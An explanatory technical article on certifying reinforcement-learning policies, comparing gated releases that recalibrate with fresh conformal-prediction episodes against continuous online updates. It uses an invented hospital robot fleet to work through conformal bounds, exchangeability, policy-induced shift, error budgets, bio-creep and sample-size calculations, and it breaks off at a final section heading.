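# Gated policy releases with fresh calibration versus continuous online policy updates

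## What are the two regimes, and why does an update void a policy's certificate?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. The rule it learns for choosing actions, usually a neural network, is called a policy. Training can continue after the system starts work. A robot that carries medicines around a hospital, for example, can learn from corridors, crowds and habits that no simulator contained. But the people in those corridors want to know how often the robot will do something harmful, and that is much easier to find out if the policy does not change.

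Operators have two basic ways of improving a policy after deployment. In the gated regime, they deploy only frozen versions, each of which must first pass a test on new trips. In the continuous regime, the deployed policy updates as experience arrives, with no test between updates. The operator then relies on a long-run guarantee, which limits the average error rate over many rounds but not the error rate in any single round. Various methods combine elements of both regimes.

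### A month in the life of a robot fleet

In an invented example, a hospital's fleet of delivery robots completes 500 trips a day. Each trip, from pick-up to drop-off, is an episode. After each episode, the operator computes an episode cost that scores the harm done, here the number of seconds the robot spent within half a metre of a walking person. This cost should not exceed the budget b, which is six seconds. The hospital tolerates at most 1% of episodes going over budget, which allows five trips a day, or 150 of the 15,000 trips in a thirty-day month.

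Under the gated regime, the fleet begins the month on version 1, a policy whose parameters (the numbers inside the network) stay fixed until the next release. The fleet adds 500 episodes to the log each day, and engineers train on that log on separate machines, which doesn't affect the robots in use. Suppose that by day 20 the engineers have a candidate they like, and they freeze it as version 2. Version 2 then runs, say, 1,000 new trips under supervision while version 1 handles the other deliveries. The engineers use these trips only to compute a bound on version 2's cost, not to train or to choose between candidates. This is fresh calibration. If the bound is at or below b, version 2 takes over the whole fleet, perhaps on day 25. Otherwise, version 1 stays and the engineers go back to training. Over the month, the policy in general use changes at most once.

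Under the continuous regime, the same month has no release day. With an update every night, the fleet runs thirty different policies, each for 500 trips. With an update after every trip, it runs 15,000 policies for one trip each. The same trips provide the deliveries, the training data and the only evidence about safety. The operator keeps a running count of over-budget trips and adjusts how cautious the robots are in response. For example, the operator might increase the distance the robots keep from people after an over-budget trip and reduce it slightly after a trip that stays within budget.

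### From old costs to a bound on the next one

A version that passes the gate gets a certificate, which states that its episode cost exceeds b with probability at most α. The statement itself is wrong with probability at most δ. For the fleet, α is 1%. The simplest way to build such a statement is split conformal prediction, which turns a list of past errors or costs into an upper limit for the next one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the standard account. The "split" separates the data used to develop a model from the data used to measure it, as with the fleet's training log and its 1,000 test trips.

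The conformal bound is the k-th smallest cost from n calibration episodes run with the frozen version. Here k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

In an invented example, nine trips have costs, in sorted order, of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.7, 2.1, 2.8, 3.3 and 5.0 seconds. If α is 10%, then k = ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, and the bound is the ninth cost, 5.0 seconds.

A tenth trip's cost stays below 5.0 with probability 90% if the trip is the same kind of event as the other nine. The nine sorted costs divide the number line into ten gaps, with one below the smallest cost, eight between neighbours, and one above the largest. Any of the ten trips could equally well have come last, so before anyone looks at the numbers, the tenth cost is equally likely to land in each gap. It breaks the bound only if it lands in the top gap, which has a probability of one in ten.

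The general proof is the same argument with letters. Call the calibration costs C₁ to Cₙ and the next cost Cₙ₊₁, and assume for now that no two are equal. Let R be the rank of Cₙ₊₁ among all n+1 costs, so R = 1 means Cₙ₊₁ is the smallest.

- R is equally likely to be any of 1, 2, …, n+1. So the probability that R is at most k equals k/(n+1).
- If R is at most k, then at most k−1 of the old costs lie below the new one. The k-th smallest old cost therefore lies above it, and the bound holds. If R is larger than k, the bound fails.
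- By the choice of k, k is at least (n+1)(1−α). So k/(n+1), the probability that the bound holds, is at least 1−α.

Ties between costs can only raise that probability. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses the same proof for a release gate on language-model systems. It also shows that without ties the probability exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1), so the method is only slightly conservative.

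More trips give a finer set of quantiles. Adding ten costs to the nine (0.3, 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.4, 2.6, 3.9 and 4.4) makes n = 19. At α = 10%, k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the bound is the second-largest cost, 4.4 seconds. At the fleet's real α of 1%, k = ⌈20 × 0.99⌉ = 20, but there are only nineteen costs. The convention is then to set the bound to infinity, as *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) states explicitly. At 1%, a finite bound requires at least 99 calibration episodes.

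The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the cost distribution or the quality of the policy. A reckless version gets a valid bound, but the bound is high, so the version fails the gate. A valid bound can also be uninformative. Hounzinhin and colleagues applied the recipe to a simulated tutoring policy, predicting the gap in outcomes between two groups of students. They calibrated on 100 cohorts at α = 5%, which puts the bound at position 96, and 98 of 100 new cohorts fell inside the predicted interval. But the intervals were about 0.94 wide, so wide compared with the gaps that they gave almost no information about whether a gap was near zero.

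The 90% in the example is a marginal guarantee, meaning it holds on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. The nineteen trips actually drawn may have been lucky, and a calibration-conditional guarantee accounts for this through the second number, δ.

### The step that needs exchangeability

The proof used one assumption, exchangeability, which it expressed as "the same kind of event". Costs are exchangeable if reordering them, calibration and future ones together, leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent sequences. Suppose the whole month either falls in flu season or does not, and every trip, old or new, meets the same crowding. The costs then run high together or low together, but no order of them is more likely than another. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the general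 fact that any mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable.

Only the first line of the proof, which says that the new cost's rank is uniform, needs exchangeability. The next line, that a rank of at most k puts the new cost below the k-th old one, holds for any list of distinct numbers, and the last line is rounding. Without exchangeability, the operator can still sort the old costs and take the k-th, but has no reason to conclude that the new cost will fall below it with probability at least 1−α.

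Exchangeability is also why the calibration episodes must be fresh. Suppose the engineers ran five candidates, kept the one with the lowest costs, and reused those trips as its calibration sample. Its low costs would be due partly to a better policy and partly to luck. The luck would not carry over to its next trip, so that trip's cost would tend to rank high among the old ones.

### What changes when the policy changes

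If version 2 drives faster than version 1, it reaches people sooner after they notice it, and they react differently. Someone who used to walk around a slow robot now freezes in front of it or jumps aside late. The nineteen costs above came from slow robots, so a trip by a fast robot is not a twentieth draw from the same process. Swapping it with one of the old trips would change the joint distribution, and the rank of its cost is no longer uniform.

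We can roughly estimate the error by assuming that the extra speed adds one second to every trip's closeness cost. A fast trip then exceeds the 4.4-second bound whenever the corresponding slow trip would have had a cost above 3.4 seconds. Judging by the nineteen old costs, that happens in roughly 15 to 20% of trips, but the operator believes it happens in 10%.

This is a policy-induced shift, a change in the distribution of outcomes caused by changing the policy. It voids the certificate without necessarily making it false. If version 2 had driven more slowly, the old bound might well have still held, with room to spare, but the operator could not have proved that from the old costs. The ranking argument does not distinguish small updates from large ones, though whether some other argument can carry a certificate across a small change is a separate question.

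In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured the effect on 192 recorded one-step transitions from 15 episodes of a real robot arm picking, pushing and folding. They used a frozen world model, which predicts the next camera image (in compressed form) from the current images and the arm's movement. They reweighted the transitions so that calibration favoured small movements and deployment favoured large ones, on which the model's errors were bigger. The physics and the predictor stayed the same. Bounds designed to hold 90% of the time held 90.2% of the time with no shift, and 81.6%, 69.0% and 55.0% as the shift grew. Because the arm made no new movements, these results show only the effect of changing the mix of actions, and leave out any reaction from the surroundings, such as a pedestrian being startled.

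*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car planning its route past a pedestrian who reacts to it. The planner predicts the pedestrian's path, draws a tube around the prediction, and keeps the car clear of the tube. Conformal calibration sets the tube's radius so that the real path should stay inside in 90% of runs. This is circular, because the radius determines how the car drives, the driving determines how the pedestrian moves, and the pedestrian's movement determines the right radius.

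When the radius came from a single early calibration, the share of runs inside the tube fell to near zero. The set-up suggests that this happened because the pedestrian moves away more strongly as the car gets closer, and the predictor deliberately ignores this reaction. Calibration data that contain little of the reaction give a small radius, about 0.54, while the valid methods settled near 0.78. The small radius lets the car pass closer, which provokes the movements that were missing from the data.

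A second result matters for a fleet that updates its policy every night, because calibration data can be only one day old and still come from the wrong policy. One of the rules recalibrated on 1,000 new runs each round, but it used the radius measured under the current policy for the next policy. Its coverage also fell to near zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius, and with it the policy, had stopped changing much.

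An update does not always do much damage. In the same work, a quadcopter flew among five others that had learned to avoid collisions with every neighbour. The shift between successive policies stayed small, and even the rules without a valid guarantee had no collisions. How much costs change after an update has to be measured, because it cannot be determined from the old costs.

### When the world changes instead

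A certificate can also fail while the policy stays exactly as it was. The hospital opens a new ward, visiting hours double, a contractor relays the floor. Mittal and Gupta's notation helps to keep the cases apart. They write the probability of what happens in one step as a product:

The probability of seeing state s, action a and outcome y together is (how often the system is in state s) × (how likely the policy is to choose action a there) × (how likely outcome y is to follow).

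A new policy immediately changes the middle factor. It then changes the first, because different actions lead to different states, but the last factor can stay the same. Even without a policy update, a new floor surface changes the last factor, and a crowd of extra visitors changes the first.

The literature does not always separate temporal drift from policy mismatch. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025), on conformal methods for evaluating reinforcement-learning policies, treats them as distinct departures from exchangeability, both of which need correcting when the data come from another policy. Mouzouni classifies an update of the system as temporal drift. The two can also be hard to separate in practice. If hospital staff learn over several weeks that the robots now drive fast, and start to walk differently even when a robot is slow, then the new policy has also changed how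 the environment responds to the same robot behavior.

The distinction is still useful to an operator, because engineers know when and why a policy-induced shift happens and can schedule a test for it. Changes in the world come without warning, and until someone checks for them, a frozen policy is no better protected than one that is still learning.

### The choice

An operator who changes the policy must therefore either retest after each change or let the policy keep changing and give up a guarantee for each episode. For retesting, Hounzinhin and colleagues state that scores from different policies cannot be mixed, and that after any update the operator must freeze the new policy and calibrate it again on new cohorts. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction among existing methods, separating those that provide coverage after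 each policy update from those that limit the long-run average of misses.

With gated releases, the fleet's 1% limit can apply to the next trip by the currently deployed version, but with continuous learning it can apply only to the total over many trips. A month with 150 over-budget trips in 15,000 meets that limit even if all 150 fall in one week, when more than 4% of trips would be over budget.

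## What does passing a release gate guarantee, for one version and for many?

At the hospital's release gate, the engineers freeze a candidate, run it on n new trips and compute the conformal bound. The candidate replaces the version in service only if that bound is at most b. The bound is the k-th smallest cost, so it is at most b exactly when no more than n−k costs exceed b, and the operator only has to count over-budget trips. With α at 1%, a test of 99 trips has k = 99, so one over-budget trip is enough to fail the candidate. A test of 299 trips can include two over-budget trips and still pass, and the hospital's test of 1,000 trips can include nine.

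Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built an early gate of this kind for reinforcement learning. Their algorithm takes recorded episodes, a minimum acceptable performance and a tolerated error chance δ. It uses one fifth of the episodes to choose a single candidate policy, tests that candidate once on the other four fifths, and returns either the candidate or "No Solution Found". If it instead tested two policies on the same data and returned whichever passed, either test could be wrong, so the error rate could reach 2δ, and a real search compares far more than two policies.

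Unlike the hospital's gate, theirs bounds a policy's average score, and a policy with a good average can still go over budget too often. It also tests the candidate without running it. The algorithm takes episodes from older policies and reweights each one by how much more or less likely the candidate would have been to take the same actions. This saves trial episodes, but only works if the environment responds to a given action as it did before. When the candidate does things that the older policies never did, the reweighted average comes out too low. That error is on the safe side for a score, but for a cost like the robots', it would make new behavior look safer than it is.

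The guarantee also depends on the formula used to compute the bound. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies a held-out test to language models, computes its upper bound with Student's t-test, which is exact only if the sum of the measurements follows a normal distribution. Thomas and colleagues tried several formulas on artificial data with rare extreme values, allowing a 5% error rate. The formula that assumed nothing about the shape of the data was far too cautious, making no errors in 100,000 trials, while the t-test's error rate came close to 5% as samples grew. The hospital avoids this trade-off by counting over-budget trips. If trips are independent, that count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, however the costs are distributed.

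### Marginal and calibration-conditional guarantees

The conformal bound's 1% is marginal, meaning it averages over all the calibration samples the test might produce, but the operator gets only one of them.

With 99 trips, the bound is the largest cost. If all 99 trips happen to cost less than the true 99th percentile, the bound is too low, and future trips will exceed it more than 1% of the time. The probability of this is 0.99^99, or about 37%. The exceedance rate averaged over all possible samples still meets the 1% target because many other samples give a bound that is higher than necessary.

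In *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, Bian and Barber (2023) explain that a method's marginal guarantee can hold even if the method produces a perfect bound from 99% of samples and a worthless one, which every future cost exceeds, from the other 1%. They prove that two relatives of split conformal prediction, which save data by training and calibrating on the same examples, can behave almost this badly. In *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, Liang and Barber (2025) rule this out for those methods, but only under the assumption that the trained model barely changes when some of its training examples do.

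Split conformal prediction, which the gate uses, needs no such condition. Bian and Barber restate a result by the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk from 2012. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration sample, the true rate of exceeding the bound is at most

α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

This guarantee is calibration-conditional, meaning it applies to the sample the operator actually drew. But at n = 99 and δ = 5%, it only limits the rate to about 13%. The operator could subtract the square root from α in advance and run the recipe at that stricter level. For an α of 1%, this is possible only with about 15,000 trips or more, the fleet's entire output for a month.

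Counting overruns gives the same kind of guarantee with far fewer trips. A version that goes over budget on more than 1% of trips has a probability below 0.99^299, just under 5%, of completing 299 independent trips without an overrun. A gate that requires 299 clean trips therefore gives a certificate with α = 1% and δ = 5%. The conformal rule allows two overruns on the same 299 trips, and a version with an overrun rate of exactly 1% passes it about 42% of the time. More trips don't make the conformal rule better at rejecting such a version, because the number of allowed overruns also grows and the chance of passing approaches one half. For the hospital's 1,000 trips, a certificate at δ = 5% allows four overruns, compared with nine under the conformal rule.

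The coin-toss calculation requires costs to be independent, not just exchangeable. In the flu-season example, every trip in a month meets the same level of crowding, so the costs are exchangeable but not independent. The marginal guarantee still holds, because it averages over quiet and busy months. But after 299 clean trips in a quiet month, the operator still knows little about the overrun rate in a busy one.

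### How the gate selects lucky versions

A more serious weakness of the marginal guarantee is that the gate can pass a version that exceeds the limit. A version that goes over budget on 2% of trips, twice the limit, completes 99 clean trips with probability 0.98^99, about 13.5%. If it does, the hospital releases it, and it continues to go over budget on 2% of trips.

The theorem still holds in this case, because the chance that this version passes and then goes over budget on its next trip is 13.5% of 2%, or 0.27%, well below 1%. But the operator only cares about versions that passed, and the overrun rate after a pass is 0.27% divided by 13.5%, which is 2% again. In general, the marginal guarantee limits the overrun rate after a pass only to α divided by the probability of passing.

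The damage from this depends on the candidates. Suppose the engineers submit 100 versions, of which 90 go over budget on 2% of trips and ten on 0.1%. If release requires 99 trips without an overrun, about twelve of the bad versions and about nine of the good ones pass. More than half of the released versions then break the 1% limit, and the average overrun rate among released versions is about 1.2%.

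With 299 clean trips, a 2% version passes with probability 0.98^299, about 0.24%. The same 100 candidates now yield, on average, about seven good releases and 0.2 bad ones. (Under the conformal rule, which permits two overruns, a 2% version would pass about 6% of the time.) Even then, δ limits the chance that a given bad candidate passes, not the share of releases that are bad. If all the candidates are bad, all the releases will be bad too, though there will be fewer of them.

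### Repeated tests and the error budget

Suppose a version's true overrun rate is just above 1%, so that it passes a test at the 5% level almost 5% of the time. Each time it fails, the engineers change a detail that makes no difference and test again on fresh trips. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, even though each test is sound.

Thomas and colleagues faced this problem when they extended their one-off algorithm to repeated rounds, as Daedalus. They noted that the limit δ applied to each round separately, but stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. With δ = 5% and 20 rounds, kδ is 100%, so it gives no limit. He left open whether the smaller limit 1 − (1−δ)^k also holds, since the rounds share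 training data. It does hold if every version runs its own new episodes, because each bad version then has at most a chance δ of passing, whatever happened before.

An operator who wants one limit for the whole life of the system can set an error budget. The total chance of a wrongful release stays at δ, and each test gets a share of it. If the number of tests is known in advance, equal shares will do. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), which replaces a baseline policy only when a held-out test shows an improvement, divides δ in this way. If the tests may go on forever, the shares have to shrink. One option is to give test number j the share

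δ_j = δ / (j(j+1)).

The shares never add up to more than δ, because 1/(j(j+1)) equals 1/j − 1/(j+1). In the sum (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …, each subtracted fraction cancels with the one added next, so after J tests the total is δ × (1 − 1/(J+1)). The chance that at least one test goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the tests are independent.

With δ = 5%, the first test gets a 2.5% share, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42% and the twentieth 0.012%. Later versions therefore need more evidence to pass, about 900 clean trips for the twentieth compared with 368 for the first. Failed tests also use up shares, so submitting unfinished versions makes the gate stricter for later ones.

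### Bio-creep

The hospital tests each version against a fixed limit. Another common rule requires each new version to be about as good as the current one. Suppose version 1 goes over budget on 0.4% of trips and each new version may be worse than the last by up to 0.1 percentage points. After ten more releases the rate could be 1.4%, even if every test result was correct. In drug trials, where a new drug often has to be only "non-inferior" to an existing one, this gradual decline is called bio-creep.

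Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a developer of diagnostic software who proposes a new model in every round, and compared six rules for deciding which models to release. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only algorithms that stay fixed after approval. The simulated models classify patients as sick or healthy, and are scored on sensitivity (the share of sick patients they catch) and specificity (the share of healthy patients they clear). A new model counts as acceptable relative to an old one if neither score is more than five points worse and at least one is better.

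The first simulation ran for 200 rounds, and its proposals got steadily worse. Each proposal lost 2.5 points on one score and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two scores swapped roles each time, so any single step looked acceptable. The second simulation ran for 100 rounds. Its proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between 10 rounds of decline and 10 of improvement. Each simulation had 50 repetitions.

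| Rule | What a new model must be acceptable to | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | no new models allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Blind | nothing, all pass | not shown | 0.711 |
| Reset | the most recently approved model | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | the original model | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| BAC | every model approved so far | 0.778 | 0.799 |
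| BABR | as BAC, with extra allowance for clear improvements | 0.777 | 0.799 |

Neither simple rule, Reset or Baseline, was safe in both simulations. In the first, Reset approved about ten models, counting the original, and lost seven points of sensitivity, while the two stricter rules approved about two models. In the second, the original model was easy to beat after fifteen rounds of improvement, so Baseline also approved most of the later models as quality declined, about 43 models in all.

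BAC ("bad approval count") limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. Here, δ is the tolerated chance of a wrong approval, which statisticians call "alpha".

- Gatekeeping. BAC compares the candidate with each approved model in turn, from the oldest to the newest, and stops at the first failure. It doesn't have to divide its alpha among these comparisons. To get through wrongly, a candidate must first win against the oldest model that it really falls short of, and that is a single test.
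- Group-sequential testing. Data arrive gradually, and a candidate may wait several rounds for a verdict. BAC checks the evidence at planned points and splits the alpha among those checks, so looking repeatedly doesn't raise the total chance of error.
- Alpha-investing. BAC starts with an allowance of 0.2 bad approvals, spends part of it on each candidate, and gets that part back once the candidate is more than 15 rounds in the past. BABR can also earn allowance when a release proves clearly better than the previous benchmark.

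In the first two simulations, BAC and BABR made no bad approvals. Reset's expected number of bad approvals in a window reached 1.18 under steady decline, and Baseline's reached 6.3 under alternating decline and improvement.

The strict rules were slower to approve good models. When the developer simply retrained on a growing data set for 40 rounds, average sensitivity was 0.825 under BAC and BABR, 0.840 under Reset and 0.922 under Blind. Sensitivity reached about 0.95 under all four rules by the end. A fixed model would have stayed at 0.574, so even the strict rules kept most of the improvement.

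The moving window makes this guarantee weaker than an error budget. An allowance of 0.2 per 15 rounds could add up to nearly three bad approvals over 200 rounds. With an infinitely long window, the rule would permanently use up its allowance and eventually approve almost nothing, which statisticians call alpha-death. Feng and colleagues suggest that automatic approvals might run for a couple of years at a time, with a thorough review by human experts in between.

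The hospital's fixed limit prevents the rate of over-budget trips from rising above 1%, but the rate can still creep up to 1% over successive versions. Version 1 might go over budget on 0.2% of trips and version 8 on 0.9%, and both certificates would be valid. An operator who wants to keep the early safety record must also compare each new version with a reference policy, and the simulations suggest comparing it with every earlier release.

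### Populations that change over time

All of these rules assume that future patients will resemble current ones. Feng and colleagues also simulated scores that rise and fall over time. BAC still worked when the proposed models were always worse than the current one. It did badly when the models' ranking kept changing, so that a model that was worse on average looked better in some rounds. Final sensitivity was 0.633 under BAC and 0.773 under a rule that never updated.

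Feng (2020) addresses this problem in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*. The earlier rules control errors only if all the data are independent draws from one distribution. Her method, learning-to-approve, runs several approval strategies side by side, from rejecting everything to approving everything, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. It can also abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty. For the fleet, abstaining could mean handing a delivery to a human porter.

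The guarantee changes as a result. Learning-to-approve limits the average loss over the whole period to the loss assigned to abstaining plus a margin, provided the population never shifts by more than a known amount at a time. Like the long-run guarantee of the continuous regime, it doesn't limit the chance that any particular release is bad. The limit was loose in her simulations because she set the loss for abstaining equal to the first approved model's loss and the margin to 60% of that, which allowed an average loss of up to 1.6 times the first model's.

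Each of her four simulations covered 50 rounds with 75 labeled cases per round, and the population changed over time in two of them. The version of her method with twelve strategies was the only approach that matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four. In the simulation most instructive for robots, the population shifted every time a repeated t-test approved a new model. The t-test did poorly there because each approval made the evidence behind it out of date. Something similar could happen in the hospital. A few supervised robots may not change how people walk, but the whole fleet might, and then the calibration trips would no longer represent the trips after release.

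The results were less dramatic on two real data sets. On ten years of intensive-care records, a frozen model's loss in predicting deaths in hospital rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every retrained model brought the average loss down to about 0.075, while learning-to-approve and the repeated t-tests both stayed around 0.08. On Yelp reviews from 2008 to 2018, a frozen model's average error in predicting star ratings rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. The repeated t-test did best, with learning-to-approve close behind. The drift in both data sets was slow enough for ordinary tests to handle, although the intensive-care records probably understate it because their dates had been shuffled within one-year windows to protect patients' privacy.

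### Reusing calibration episodes

Fresh episodes take effort to collect, so operators are tempted to use the same ones both to choose a candidate and to test it. Suppose five candidates each go over budget on 2% of trips, and each runs 99 trips. If the engineers release any candidate that never went over budget, there is about a 52% chance that at least one will qualify. If they instead pick one of the five and test it on 99 new trips, its chance of passing is 13.5%, the same as for any one candidate in the first round.

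Training a new version on old calibration episodes does no harm if the old version has already been judged and the new one is tested on its own new trips. Version 3 can learn from every trip that version 2 made during its test. The problem arises when the same episodes are used again as evidence, as can happen with reweighted recordings or a fixed set of staged trips that every version has to complete. A version trained on those staged trips may handle them well and still do badly in an ordinary corridor.

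Thomas and colleagues wrote two variants of their repeating algorithm. Daedalus discards its test episodes each time it accepts a new policy, and Daedalus2 keeps them. Keeping them can bias later tests, because old test results influence which policy runs next, and the data from that policy influence the next candidate. They still recommended Daedalus2, because they expected the bias to be small and the growing test set to give much tighter bounds. In their experiments, the share of wrongly accepted policies was zero on a simple grid problem and on advertising data, and below 0.6% on a simulated car problem. They allowed up to 5%. The advertising results came from only ten trials, so the zero there is weak evidence. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) also reuses its test data, and reports that the added error can be negligible compared with the error from wrongly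 assuming that the environment doesn't change.

These experiments don't show what happens when developers adapt to the test more aggressively. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues looked for a guarantee that holds however the developer responds. Their test reveals only whether each candidate is approved. Even that leaks information, because the developer can propose one model after an approval and another after a rejection. Over ten tests, this creates 1,023 potential candidates. If they share a 5% error budget equally, each gets about 0.005%, about a hundredth of what each of ten tests would get with fresh data.

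They recover some of this loss by passing an approved candidate's share of the budget on to later tests. This preserves the guarantee because a correct approval uses none of the budget, and after a wrongful one, further errors don't change whether at least one has occurred. They also account for the correlation between the test results of successive models, which tend to be alike. In their experiments, these methods kept the error rate under control and approved substantially more good modifications than the equal split. Passing shares on also works with fresh episodes, so an operator whose versions keep passing can test each new one at the full δ, and the budget shrinks only when a version fails.

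## How many fresh episodes does each version need?

A marginal guarantee needs enough calibration trips for the conformal bound to be finite, which means that its position in the sorted costs, k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, can be at most n. Because n is a whole number, the rounding doesn't matter, and the condition is (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n. Rearranging gives 1 ≤ α(n+1), or

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

That is 9 trips at α = 10%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. With fewer trips, even a perfect version fails.

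### How far one sample can be off

These minimum samples give a valid bound on average, but the bound from any one sample can be well off. For independent trips, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive exactly how far. Replace each trip's cost with the share of all possible trips that would cost less. If no two costs are equal, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the costs look like, because a trip is as likely to land in the most costly tenth as in any other tenth. The share of future trips that stay below the bound is then the k-th smallest of n evenly spread random numbers. That quantity follows a standard distribution called the Beta distribution:

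coverage ~ Beta(k, n+1−k).

Its mean is k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α, and its standard deviation is about √(α(1−α)/(n+2)). Ties can again only raise the coverage.

With 100 trips and α = 1%, the bound is the largest cost among those trips. On average, about 1% of future trips exceed it, but this rate varies across samples with a standard deviation of 0.98 percentage points. More than 2% of future trips exceed the bound in about 13% of samples, and more than 3% exceed it in about 5%.

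With 1,000 trips, the bound is the tenth-largest cost, and the standard deviation falls to 0.31 points. Only about 0.5% of samples now give a bound that more than 2% of trips exceed. The share of trips that exceed the bound is above 1% for 46% of samples, up from 37% at 100 trips, but it is usually only slightly above.

### Hoeffding's inequality or an exact count

An operator who wants a certificate with δ = 5% has to allow for unlucky samples. Bian and Barber trace this kind of guarantee to work by the statisticians Samuel Wilks and Abraham Wald in the 1940s.

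One way to leave room is the stricter conformal level already described,

ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The subtracted term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 can differ from its expected value. At α = 1% and δ = 5%, ᾱ becomes positive at about 15,000 trips. It must also be large enough to give a finite bound, which raises the minimum to about 15,200 trips, all of them within budget.

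The other way is to count overruns. Suppose the gate allows up to c overruns in n trips. A version that goes over budget on exactly a share α of trips passes with probability

Σ (from i = 0 to c) of C(n, i) αⁱ (1−α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trips go over. Worse versions pass less often, so the operator needs the smallest n for which this sum is at most δ. With no overruns allowed, the sum is just (1−α)ⁿ, which gives the 299 clean trips already mentioned. With one overrun allowed, the test needs 473 trips, and with two it needs 628.

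Both methods are valid, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for overruns being rare. If a version goes over budget with probability p, the share of overruns in n trips has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). This is largest at p = 50%, where it is about five times as large as at p = 1%, and Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p. On 15,200 trips, the exact count would allow about 130 overruns, while the Hoeffding correction allows none. The smallest test needs about ln(1/δ)/(2α²) trips with Hoeffding and about ln(1/δ)/α with the exact count. Hoeffding therefore needs about 1/(2α) times as many trips, which is 50 times as many at α = 1% and 500 times as many at 0.1%.

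*A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) proves a bound for the conformal recipe that does take the low variance into account. At these settings, the bound would require about 800 clean trips.

The conformal recipe can match the exact count of 299, 473 or 628 trips if the operator replaces Hoeffding's inequality with the Beta distribution and fixes the number of allowed overruns before the test. This works because a sum of binomial probabilities can be written as a Beta probability. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) uses the same identity.

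The conformal guarantee no longer applies if the operator picks the conformal level to fit a result they have already seen. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, point to published safety checks for control systems that are based on a misreading of the guarantee. They focus on tests that record only pass or fail. With such data, the conformal method predicts either "pass" or "pass or fail", and the second prediction is always right but useless.

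Their simplest example uses two calibration trips, and the recipe predicts "pass" unless both fail. For a target failure rate of 50%, the theorem guarantees that the prediction is good enough at least 25% of the time. Suppose the true failure rate is 60%. Both trips fail with probability 36%, and the recipe then gives the useless answer, which is enough to satisfy the guarantee. In the other 64% of cases it predicts "pass", and an operator who took that to mean the failure rate is at most 50% would be wrong every time.

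Coppola and Mazo recommend a binomial confidence interval instead, which the operator can compute after seeing the count. If 3 of 1,000 trips go over budget, for example, the 95% upper limit on the overrun rate is about 0.77%. Dietrich and colleagues also worked out how much looser the conformal limit becomes when its guarantee must hold for every possible count at once. In a simulated oscillator with 1,500 test runs and δ set to one in a billion, the upper limit on the failure rate averaged 2.26% with the binomial method and 2.80% with the conformal one. With 15,000 runs, the limits were 0.73% and 0.84%.

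### The chance that a good version passes

A gate can also reject a version that meets the limit. The 299-trip test is the shortest that gives the certificate, but a version fails it if even one trip goes over budget. A version that goes over budget on 0.1% of trips, a tenth of the limit, fails about a quarter of the time.

| Overruns allowed | Trips needed | Pass rate, version at 0.1% | Pass rate, version at 0.3% |
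|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 59% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 71% |
| 4 | 913 | 99.8% | 86% |

Every row gives the same certificate, with α = 1% and δ = 5%. The extra trips only make good versions more likely to pass. If the engineers expect a version to be ten times better than the limit, 473 trips is reasonable. For a version at a third of the limit, even 913 trips leaves a 14% chance of wrongly rejecting it. A rejection is usually worse than running the extra trips, because the engineers have to decide whether the cause is a real problem or bad luck, and a retest uses up another share of the error budget.

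Starting with 299 trips and extending the test to 473 if exactly one goes over budget gives a bad version two chances to pass. A version that goes over budget on exactly 1% of trips passes the first stage with probability 4.95% and passes after the extension with probability 2.6%, so its total chance of release is about 7.6% instead of 5%. To extend a test safely, the operator has to plan the stages in advance, as in group-sequential testing. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists early stopping with risk limits among the ways to reduce the number of real robot trials.

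### The fiftieth version

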